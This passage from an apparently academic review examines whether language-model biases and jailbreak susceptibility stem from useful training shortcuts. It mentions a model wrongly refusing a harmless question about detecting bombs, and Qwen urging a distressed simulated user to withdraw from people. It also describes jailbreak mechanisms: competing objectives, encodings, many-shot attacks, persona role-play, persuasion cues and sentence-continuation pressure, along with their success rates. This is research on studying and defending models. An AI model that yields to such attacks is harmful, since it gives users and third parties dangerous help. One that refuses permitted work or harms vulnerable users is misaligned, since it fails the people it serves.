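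This last step doesn't follow. Lin and Ng counted only the label that BERT ranked highest for each sentence. A model that used only the base rate would therefore choose "negative" for 100% of the sentences, not 85%. BERT chose it for 72%, so something else must have influenced its answers to the other 28%. The supposedly blank sentences still contained ordinary words such as "competes with", and Lin and Ng had taken 20 of them from each label, so 80 of the 100 originally described an interaction. A model that could work out the right label from the remaining words would choose "negative" 20% of the time, which happens to be Lin and Ng's norm. We therefore can't tell from the 72% figure whether BERT gave the base rate too much weight or too little.

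The base rate probably isn't the whole explanation either. BERT chose "negative" about 98% of the time after training on 100 examples, 60% after 1,000 and 72% after all 25,296, so the tendency didn't simply grow with experience. Lin and Ng also trained a version on 2,000 examples of each label, repeating some of the rarer ones. When it misread a sentence on three of the four kinds of interaction, it still most often answered "negative". They suspect that this happens because the negative examples are more varied. (Thorstad says that the model was GPT-3, but Lin and Ng used GPT-3 only to paraphrase sentences.)

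Still, Thorstad's main complaint about the norm is sound, and it applies to other work. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, described a shy, helpful man called Steve to three chat models and asked how likely he was to have each of five jobs. They held that the only rational answer was to rate all five equally likely. But some jobs are more common than others, and a description of someone's character can be evidence about their job.

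Thorstad's third case is a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other." The logically correct choice is the ace and the seven, but people usually pick the ace and the two, and DeepMind's model Chinchilla also tended to pick the two. If the aim is instead to find out whether aces and twos go together, and both are rare, the ace and the two are the most informative cards. Thorstad therefore sees no more reason to call the model biased than to call people biased.

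### Whether such defences can excuse anything

With this many defences available, one of them can seem to fit any mistake. The subject may have been solving a different problem, the experimenters may have chosen the wrong norm, or the misleading information may have looked relevant. Critics call this way of arguing Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Kahneman complained that its practitioners see only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Gould and Lewontin's title alludes to the same character, but they were criticising a mistake about why a trait exists. Someone defending language models could make both mistakes by arguing that copying is reasonable and that training must therefore have favoured it.

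Thorstad denies that he is a Panglossian. He says that answering three charges of bias doesn't answer the others, and that each has to be examined separately. An earlier version of his paper conceded more. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024), a summary of that version, accepts that some framing effects in language models are real and undesirable. A framing effect occurs when describing the same options differently changes which one is chosen. In his example, Talboy and Fuller asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Bard to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease. Each model chose one programme when the outcomes were given as lives saved, and the other when they were given as the equivalent number of deaths. Bard gave consistent answers when they repeated the test five months later, so the effect isn't inevitable. The later version of Thorstad's paper mentions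 framing effects only among the charges that others have made and that still need examination.

The defences that worked for code and drugs barely apply here. The two descriptions present the same consequences, so the model hasn't received misleading evidence, and no base rate favours one programme under the first description and the other under the second.

### From misleading code to jailbreaks

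One could extend Thorstad's defence to jailbreaks by arguing that chat models learned mostly from honest requests and should therefore presume honesty, and that a model deceived by a false story has reasoned well from the information it had. By his definition, this depends on whether a person in the same position would be at fault. A pharmacist who accepts a forged prescription is at fault if the forgery is obvious, but not if it is perfect. The defence could therefore succeed for some jailbreaks and fail for others.

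The argument is weaker for recent chat models than it was for Codex. Thorstad himself says that models should not expect manipulation "unless they are trained on manipulative examples", and developers now train them on such examples. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to handle conflicts between instructions from sources with different levels of authority, using adversarial examples generated during training. Its average score on 16 tests of this ability rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. A model trained this way has been exposed to manipulation, so its training no longer justifies assuming that users are always honest. The argument is stronger for attacks unlike anything the model was trained on.

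A presumption of honesty should also give way to evidence of deceit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and that a suspicious feature appears in 90% of attacks but only 1% of honest requests. By Bayes' rule, seeing that feature multiplies the odds of an attack by 90, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 8%. A second feature that is just as telling, and independent of the first, raises it to about 89%. So a model can start out trusting nearly everyone and still have good reason to distrust a particular user. If it still treats the request as honest, it is ignoring evidence, which we would call a fault in a person. When the help requested is dangerous enough, even an 8% chance of an attack may be reason to refuse.

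In other cases, the user's honesty doesn't matter. Some jailbreaks exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions or continue a pattern, and need not contain any false claim. Developers also want models to refuse some requests no matter who is asking, so believing the user is no reason to help. And if a model refuses a request but grants it when it is reworded, without learning anything new about the request's purpose or risks, that looks like a framing effect, the kind of bias Thorstad conceded. The philosopher Raphaël Millière goes further and sees yielding to a jailbreak as a failure to reason about conflicting norms.

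Even when this defence excuses the model, it doesn't excuse the developer. A cashier who grew up among honest people may not be to blame for falling for a swindler, but the employer is to blame if he knows that swindlers come in every day and leaves the cashier alone at the till without any warning. Developers know that people attack their public models, and they decide what the models are trained on. Thorstad's argument doesn't address that decision, because he sets aside biases that come from unrepresentative training data. He advises judging models in the environments where people propose to use them, and he supports improving them with more representative data. For a public chat model, that data would have to include attacks.

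## Whether training produces these shortcuts because they work

Thorstad's defence concerns whether a model would be justified in presuming that its input is honest, not how models came to have that presumption or any other shortcut. It's easy to make up a story about why training would have rewarded a known shortcut. A more demanding test is to use what training rewards to predict an error that nobody has looked for, and then look for it.

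### Errors predicted from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the problem that language models are trained to solve predicts how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do on different tasks. They borrowed the approach from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than related jays that depend less on stored food, as one would expect from the problem each species has to solve. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that they would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where its likelihood should make no difference.

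Decoding a simple cipher is a task of this kind. If every letter in a message has been moved 13 places along the alphabet, moving them back gives exactly one answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when it was a string of improbable words in scrambled order. Some of its wrong answers were fluent sentences with little connection to the message. For example, with a shift of 12 places, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

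McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second how common that answer is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a fit of zero, so the second factor wouldn't matter. A model that is unsure of the decoding relies on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a rare word fits with probability 0.6 and a common word with probability 0.4, but the common word turns up ten times as often. The common word is then favored by 4 to 0.6, or almost 7 to 1. Choosing it is a mistake whenever the rare word was right, but over many ordinary messages no other policy makes fewer mistakes than weighing fit by frequency. This policy takes account of the base rate, which most people ignored in the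 taxi-cab problem.

This is a good candidate for an adaptation because it reduces errors on ordinary text, though it causes errors on text that researchers deliberately made unlike ordinary text. The evidence is also better than an after-the-fact explanation, because McCoy and colleagues predicted the effect from the training task. But they didn't retrain a model on different text to see whether the effect changed, and they left instruction tuning out of their analysis. They also warn, citing Gould and Lewontin, that explaining a system by its goals can mislead.

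Their prediction that models do worse on rare tasks also held up. Both models decoded text shifted by 13 letters much better than text shifted by 2, which is no harder to decode but about 60 times rarer on the Internet. This is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the models may just have had less practice with shifts of 2.

Both effects persisted in a later model trained to reason, although the rarity of a task mattered less. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, it was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than reverse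 alphabetical order when every word on the list began with the same letter.

Counting errors show a similar pattern. When GPT-4 had 29 letters to count, it answered 30, which is a much more common number in text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items. The median model lost count at around 50. Past their limits, models were often off by just a few items, but many of the answers that were off by more than ten were round numbers. A bias toward common numbers doesn't explain all the errors, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often short by exactly 100, with the last digit still right, even when it had to write the answer in words.

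The clearest recent case involves riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In their version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday. Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

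Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the same memory helped with the original and hurt with the altered version. *BrainBench* (2026) explains the car-wash mistake in the same way, since walking is the right answer to most questions that sound similar. To confirm that, someone would have to count such questions in the training text.

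### Which stage of training a bias comes from

Researchers can sometimes test the effects of training by changing it, rather than inferring them from a finished model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated whether cognitive biases come from pretraining (the text-prediction stage), from the instruction data used afterwards, or from chance. They measured 32 biases in two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt containing something that might sway it. In the anchoring test, for example, the second prompt begins by asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means no systematic bias.

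The researchers trained each model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed, to measure how much chance affected the biases. Some biases were strong with one seed and near zero with another. The averages across seeds partly matched the pattern of biases in the developers' own versions of the models (correlations of 0.49 and 0.59). The researchers then trained each model on the other's instruction data, again with three seeds.

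The resulting models were more like models that shared their pretraining than models that shared their instruction data. If we treat each model's 32 scores as coordinates, models with different pretraining were on average about 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining. The difference for instruction data was about 4%. A standard measure of how well groups separate gives 1 for perfect separation and 0 for overlapping groups. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained showed the same ordering.

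Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining. The experiment supports ranking pretraining above instruction data, but 0.104 is a weak separation, so much of the variation between models has some other source. The biases also aren't fully formed after pretraining. One of the tests measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before instruction tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on one version of this test and T5 scored −0.03, both near zero. The versions tuned by their developers scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. After the swap, most models were still biased in the same direction as their original family. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that later training brings out. The untuned models may also have scored near zero partly because they weren't good at answering questions.

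Their comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the network, because OLMo and T5 have different architectures. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes some biases about the order of items to the design of transformers, in which each token can usually draw only on the tokens before it. A bias with that origin would be a by-product of the design rather than an adaptation, whatever the training text contained. McCoy and colleagues give the comparison of the blind spot in the human eye, which doesn't improve vision but exists because the optic nerve has to leave the retina somewhere.

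Later stages of training affect some biases more than others. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested Olmo-3-7B at four stages of training with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice. After instruction tuning, the model always named the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and it usually still did when the question was about a picture for a birthday invitation. It usually said 42 when asked for a random number, but rarely chose 42 for a raffle ticket. Vo and colleagues call preferences that survive such rewording deep and the others shallow. Deep preferences appeared on 9.8% of requests after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. These preferences aren't cognitive biases in the usual sense, but the result suggests that a model's habits may not all have the same origin.

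Social stereotypes provide the most direct evidence that a bias follows the training text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 snapshots of models taken during training. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one that fitted a stereotype and one that didn't, such as a sentence calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for the stereotype grew fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The preference was strongest for pairs whose stereotyped words appeared together most often in the training text.

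Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, explains why text prediction would have this effect. The word "nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what a nurse is, and near "she" because most nurses today are women. Learning either association lowers the model's penalty, which doesn't distinguish definitions from stereotypes. On this account, stereotypes are harmful adaptations to text prediction.

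### Copying an error that people have described

A model could also learn a shortcut for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. Suppose a model turns down a coin toss that would win it $6 or lose it $5. It might have been trained on thousands of gambles and rewarded for the money it ended up with, in a setting where caution about losses earned more money. Caution would then have been useful to the model. Or it might have been trained on many accounts of people turning down such bets, so that "reject" was usually the right word to predict. Training would then have rewarded accurate prediction of what people do, and the model would have become reckless if the people in the text had been reckless.

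A copied error of this kind is partly an adaptation. Predicting that a cautious person will refuse the bet improves the model's score in training. But refusing the bet when a user asks for the model's own choice is a by-product, because the training score didn't depend on whether refusing was a good idea. The ecological defence of heuristics therefore applies only indirectly. Caution about losses may have served people well in their own lives, but the model copied it from their writing without living in their circumstances.

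Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that models copy human behaviour in this way even when the text calls it a bias. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They estimated this weight, λ, from the coin tosses a model would accept. A λ of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. If a model accepts a toss that could win $6 or lose $4 but refuses one that could win $6 or lose $5, its λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

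In one experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models a prompt describing an invented study in which most people had been either loss averse or eager to gamble. GPT-4o's loss aversion (λ) was about 1.24 after the first description and 1.07 after the second, while Qwen's was 1.74 and about 0.93. The size of the invented study, 10,583 participants or 43, made no significant difference. In another experiment, they gave the models abstracts of real scientific papers. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after one reporting strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one reporting hardly any. Qwen's λ differed much less between those two abstracts, at 1.17 after the first and 1.05 after the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

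These experiments show that a description in the prompt can change a model's choices, but they don't show that descriptions in the training text gave models their biases, because no one changed the training text. The instructions also make the results with the abstracts less surprising. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". When that information is a report on how people treat losses, a model following the instructions may well answer as those people would.

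A similar objection applies to their most striking example of bad logic. They told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value but that people "tend to treat them differently", and that people preferred, for instance, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer 12 to 11, so this isn't evidence that people favour Tenits. The models favoured Tenits anyway. But here too, a reader who presumes that the input is honest and relevant would take these examples as illustrations of the difference just mentioned.

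The models didn't copy people blindly either. When people actually preferred one currency, the models followed them in 37.5% of runs if doing so didn't lower the expected winnings, but in only 17% if it halved them.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger models made some human errors more often and others less often. If copying were the whole explanation, larger models should make every kind of human error more often, since they are better at predicting what people write. The researchers gave 16 classic questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, and collected 100 answers to each question from every model. Six questions tested preferences, and ten tested beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

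One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you are given $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you are given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues called a model's answer human-like if it matched the mistake most people make, and rational if it followed the standard economic theory of choice.

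The newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

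Memory might account for some of the improvement on beliefs, because the questions are famous and textbooks print the answers. But Bini and colleagues also had models forecast new series of numbers, in which each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. People overestimate that fraction, and so did the smaller models. The larger models got it nearly right when forecasting one step ahead, but overestimated it at five steps. The models couldn't have memorised these series, so at least some of the improvement came from better estimation.

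Bini and colleagues conjecture that human-like preferences come partly from training on human feedback, and rational beliefs partly from more data and computing power. A newer model differs from its predecessor in its data, architecture and feedback, so we can't tell from comparing them which change mattered. Itzhak and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, because they swapped instruction data, not human ratings. Still, the conjecture would explain the contrast between preferences and beliefs, because a rater can mark a wrong probability as an error but, if they share the usual attitude to losses, may see nothing to correct in an answer that reflects it.

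Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points on preferences and three on beliefs. The prompt was ineffective when they added a summary of the relevant human biases and a warning to avoid them. This result bears on whether models copy human biases, and it fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's claim that calling something a mistake doesn't stop a model from making it.

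Training models to reason may also affect some biases but not others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing effects better than other models but did no better on the other biases tested.

### What it would take to show selection

We can't tell why a bias appeared just from knowing when it did. A bias that dates from pretraining may have developed because it helped with prediction, because of the architecture, or because the model copied something people do. It can also survive later training that didn't favour it. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes changed little after pretraining. This could mean that instruction tuning and human feedback rewarded the stereotypes, and so kept them because they worked, or just that nothing in those stages penalised them.

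Changing the training data is more informative. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender stereotyping on both of their tests, which suggests that Reddit text had contributed to it. But it also raised racial stereotyping on one test and lowered it on the other, and mixing two sources in different proportions had no consistent effect. Across ten runs that differed only in their random seed, overall stereotyping varied by about 4 percentage points, while stereotyping about physical appearance varied by 19. So training text can push a bias in a predictable direction, but much of the bias's strength depends on chance, as it did with the pronoun models.

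Even a bias that follows the data perfectly might have been copied, rather than favoured by training because it worked. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar models with and without the shortcut and find that the ones without it scored worse on the training task. Wurgaft and colleagues could do something close to this because their networks were small and their tasks artificial. The studies of origins described above mostly measured stereotypes and errors from psychology textbooks, not a chat model's trust in its users. It is easier to argue that training favoured following instructions, because developers write demonstrations of it and reward it on purpose.

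## Whether jailbreaks use the capacities that make models helpful

Even if training favoured instruction following, jailbreaks may succeed through some other weakness. So for each capacity they seem to exploit, we need evidence both that it helps people in ordinary use and that the jailbreaks depend on it.

### Two ways safety training can fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, and researchers still use this distinction to classify jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt brings what the model learned from text prediction and instruction tuning into conflict with what it learned from refusal training. To refuse, the model would have to disobey an instruction that looks harmless or break off a text at an unlikely point. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model understands the prompt because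 pretraining covered that kind of text, but refusal training did not. The paper's clearest example is a request in an unusual encoding. Large models learn some encodings from the Internet, but the examples that teach refusal are probably almost all in plain language.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks obtained an on-topic answer to more than 96% of harmful requests, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' safety tests, and they worked better than the jailbreaks then in circulation. These models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest. The distinction between the two ideas has remained more useful, partly because it led to new attacks as well as describing old ones.

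The case for adaptation is stronger when a jailbreak exploits competing objectives than when it exploits mismatched generalisation. When objectives compete, the model does something that training rewarded and that usually helps the user, such as following an instruction. Mismatched generalisation also involves a useful capacity, since a programmer may want a model to read encoded text. But the attack works because the model doesn't refuse harmful requests in that encoding, and refusing them would make it no less useful to the programmer. The model fails to refuse because pretraining covered a much wider range of text than refusal training did.

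The gap can still be described in ecological terms if the shortcut is taken to be the refusal itself. If nearly all the harmful requests in refusal training were in plain language, a model could do well by recognising their usual wording. Encoding a request removes that wording, so the attack would exploit a mismatch in how the model detects harm rather than its willingness to help.

Making models larger should also affect the two failures differently. Wei and colleagues argued that a larger model would still have competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what training rewards. Mismatched generalisation might get worse, since a larger model understands more kinds of input that refusal training hasn't covered.

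### Following instructions

People rely on a model's ability to follow instructions when they ask for a summary in three sentences or a letter without jargon. Some jailbreaks use this ability by adding instructions that look harmless but are hard for the model to follow while refusing the request.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of such instructions mattered by reversing what the instructions in one attack asked for. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden help on any request in their set. This suggests that the original attack worked because GPT-4 followed the instructions, as it would with a harmless request, and not because the prompt looked strange. The evidence comes only from the model's outputs, so it can't show whether GPT-4 used the same internal process for the attack as for harmless requests.

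The result also doesn't show that a helpful model has to obey such instructions. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to give less weight to instructions from sources with less authority, and it behaved unsafely less often. A model can follow most instructions, as ordinary users need, and still ignore one whose only effect is to prevent a refusal.

### Learning from examples

In-context learning lets people teach a model a task without spelling out the rules. Someone who wants to sort customer complaints in an unusual way can paste in a few sorted ones, and the model will usually follow the same scheme when sorting the rest. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this with a long series of examples in which an assistant misbehaves.

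Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, studied the attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They confirmed an earlier finding by Anil and colleagues that the attack gets stronger according to a power law. If *L* is the model's average penalty per token on the forbidden answer (−log *p*, as in text prediction) and *n* is the number of examples, then approximately

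*L* = *C* × *n*^(−α)

where *C* and α are constants. If α were 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples would halve the penalty. For a one-token answer, a fall in the penalty from 2 to 1 would raise the probability of that answer from about 14% to about 37%. The model also did better on a harmless learning task when it had more examples, up to a point. We would expect this similarity if the attack used ordinary in-context learning, but a different mechanism could also grow stronger with more examples.

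A failed defence provides more direct evidence that the attack shares a mechanism with normal learning from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tried changing the model's internal activity while it read the prompt, to help it distinguish the user's text from its own. Weak interventions didn't stop the attack, and strong ones also disrupted normal learning from examples. We would expect this if the two shared a mechanism, but a strong enough disturbance may disrupt almost anything a model does.

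Further training was much more successful. The researchers used about 4,000 examples, including attacks followed by appropriate replies, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. Two language models then judged replies to new attacks. When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting people, the original model replied appropriately only 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge. The retrained model did so 97% or 100% of the time. On one set of harmful questions, appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98%. On two sets from sources not used in training, they rose from 71% to 99% and from about 79% to 96%.

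The retrained model kept its capacity for harmless in-context learning. When shown rows of ones and zeros, each paired with a row of the words "odds" and "evens", it did essentially as well as the original model at working out the rule. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and its scores on a standard conversation test didn't change significantly.

One result suggested that retraining had made the model's ordinary replies worse. When the judges compared replies in real conversations from the site Chatbot Arena, they preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the retrained model's about 20% of the time. The retrained model gave fewer explanations and lists. But when the judges rated each reply on its own, they found both models' replies equally appropriate, so the replies seem to differ mostly in style. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more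 varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce the difference.

This model could therefore learn from examples without being open to the attack. The attack may still have used the same mechanism as harmless learning, with the model learning not to apply that mechanism to examples of an assistant misbehaving. The test of harmless learning was also limited, because it used one simple task and the training had included puzzles to protect that ability.

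The result also differs from that of Anil and colleagues. In their experiments, retraining raised *C*, so an attacker needed more examples, but left α unchanged, so adding examples remained as effective as before. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, the curve became much flatter and sometimes stopped falling. However, they tested at most 48 examples, and a larger model can read far longer prompts.

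### Playing a role

People can use a model that plays roles to rehearse a job interview, practise ordering food in French or write dialogue for a villain. Attackers exploit the same ability by asking the model to play a character who would give the forbidden help.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded them while each model answered questions as itself and in up to 275 roles. If we treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, the model's usual behaviour as an assistant has one average position and its behaviour in other roles has another. Lu and colleagues call the line between the two averages the Assistant Axis.

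When they moved the models' activations slightly away from the assistant end of this line, the models more often fully adopted ordinary roles, such as lawyer or debugger, and invented names or life stories for themselves. Jailbreaks that relied on a character succeeded less often when the researchers moved the activations towards the assistant end. Without any intervention, these jailbreaks obtained harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same questions directly. Moving activations along this line therefore affects both harmless role-play and the success of the attacks.

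Lu and colleagues also tried a more selective intervention:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and *h*·*v* is how far the activation lies towards the assistant end. If *h*·*v* is below a threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ. For example, if τ is 5, a value of 2 becomes 5 and a value of 7 stays the same. Applying the formula to Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

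None of these tests measured role-play, which is the ability we would expect the intervention to damage. In one conversation, Qwen still took on a character after the intervention but stopped giving harmful advice. That is encouraging, but one conversation is not enough to show whether the model would still write a convincing villain.

Lu and colleagues found that models gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, even though the two characters were about equally far from the assistant end. The harm therefore depends partly on which character the model plays, so a developer might be able to prevent much of it without making the model worse at playing characters in general.

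A model that leaves the assistant role easily may help users who want fiction but harm users who come for support. Over long conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the assistant role without any attack. In one such conversation, Qwen encouraged a simulated user in distress to withdraw from other people.

### Believing what users say about themselves

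A model gives better answers if it considers who is asking. A nurse who asks about a drug, for example, may need more detail than a patient. The model usually can't check what users say about themselves, but it would be less useful to honest people if it treated every such statement as a lie. Attackers can exploit this trust by inventing an identity or a relationship that seems to justify the request.

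The largest related experiments tested how models respond to persuasion. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations in which they asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. They tested seven principles that psychologists use to explain human persuasion, including authority (people defer to experts) and unity (people help members of their own group). For each principle, they compared a prompt that used it with a similar prompt that didn't. Overall, the principles raised compliance from 33% to 72%.

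The same team later described this as a preliminary study and repeated it with newer models and harder requests. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. Each request concerned one of six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, and unity from 23% to 45%.

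Because the prompts were matched, the results show that the social cue itself made a difference. The rates are less informative about how often models comply with harmful requests in general, because the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, leaving room for persuasion to work. They also warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

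The trials are indirect evidence about trust in users. Only some of the principles concern anyone's identity, and the second trial's published examples for authority and unity put the model in an imagined scene where someone else asks the question. The model's response could therefore come from role-play as much as from belief. The trials also didn't test whether the same cues improve answers to harmless questions, or whether ignoring them would make a model less helpful.

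Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn to respond to persuasion during training, because human writing is full of people who defer to experts and do favours for relatives, and raters tend to prefer polite, cooperative answers. They present this as the most plausible explanation, not an established one. If this is right, the response to unity, such as an appeal to family ties, looks more like a copied habit than a way of using evidence. Whether a request comes from a relative has little bearing on whether the answer would be dangerous, whereas a person's profession can be relevant if the claim is true.

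### Finishing what the model has started

Readers expect text to be coherent, and a model that changed direction mid-sentence would be hard to use. Some attacks exploit this by getting the model to start an answer, so that it would have to break off to refuse.

In a 2025 analysis on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team traced how this happened in one jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The jailbreak disguised the subject of a dangerous request. The model gave a little of the forbidden information in its first sentence and refused in the second. To find out why it refused so late, the researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning.

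The delay had two causes. At first, the model hadn't recognised the request. It produced the dangerous word piece by piece without representing what the word meant, and even after writing it, failed to connect it with what the user wanted done. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for the complete request at that point, the model could refuse at once. This part of the attack is a case of mismatched generalisation, because the disguise kept refusal training from taking effect.

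By the time the model recognised the request, it had already begun to answer. Just after the opening phrase, there was about a 5% chance that it would switch to a refusal. A few words later, it avoided giving details in about 30% of completions. But after the first specific detail, it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. Features that mark the start of a new sentence then helped to trigger the refusal.

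When the researchers switched those features off and let the change affect which earlier words the model attended to, the model kept complying. When they instead held its attention fixed, it still refused, but in different words. They concluded that sentence boundaries probably matter mainly through attention, which their method couldn't trace. The pressure to finish a sentence is therefore a well-supported but incomplete explanation of the delay.

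The same pressure can keep a model refusing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a model that refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb because of the way the question was written. Partway through its refusal, the model wrongly said the question was about creating explosives. The researchers think it had begun a sentence about what it doesn't provide and needed something objectionable to complete it. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the model described the question correctly. This supports a shared mechanism, because a general tendency towards coherence should affect refusals as well as harmful answers. The researchers present the finding as preliminary, and both analyses rest on a few prompts to a single model.

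Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the same conflict in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared prompts that the models usually refused with versions that strengthened the tendency to continue the text. They then searched for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Only a few heads had a large effect. The jailbreak succeeded more often when they switched off some of these, which they called safety heads, and less often when they switched off others, which they called continuation heads.

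This is causal evidence that some parts of a model push towards compliance and others towards refusal. But the name "continuation heads" refers to what these heads do during an attack. To show that they also make ordinary writing coherent, researchers would have to switch them off during harmless conversations and see whether the writing got worse.

Coherence across a whole conversation may matter too. In Meincke and colleagues' second trial, the principle with the largest effect was commitment, the tendency to act consistently with what one has already done, which raised compliance from 47% to 83%. That could reflect the same pressure that keeps a sentence coherent, or it could be in-context learning from the model's own earlier answer, and the trial can't distinguish between them.

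### Encodings and nonsense strings

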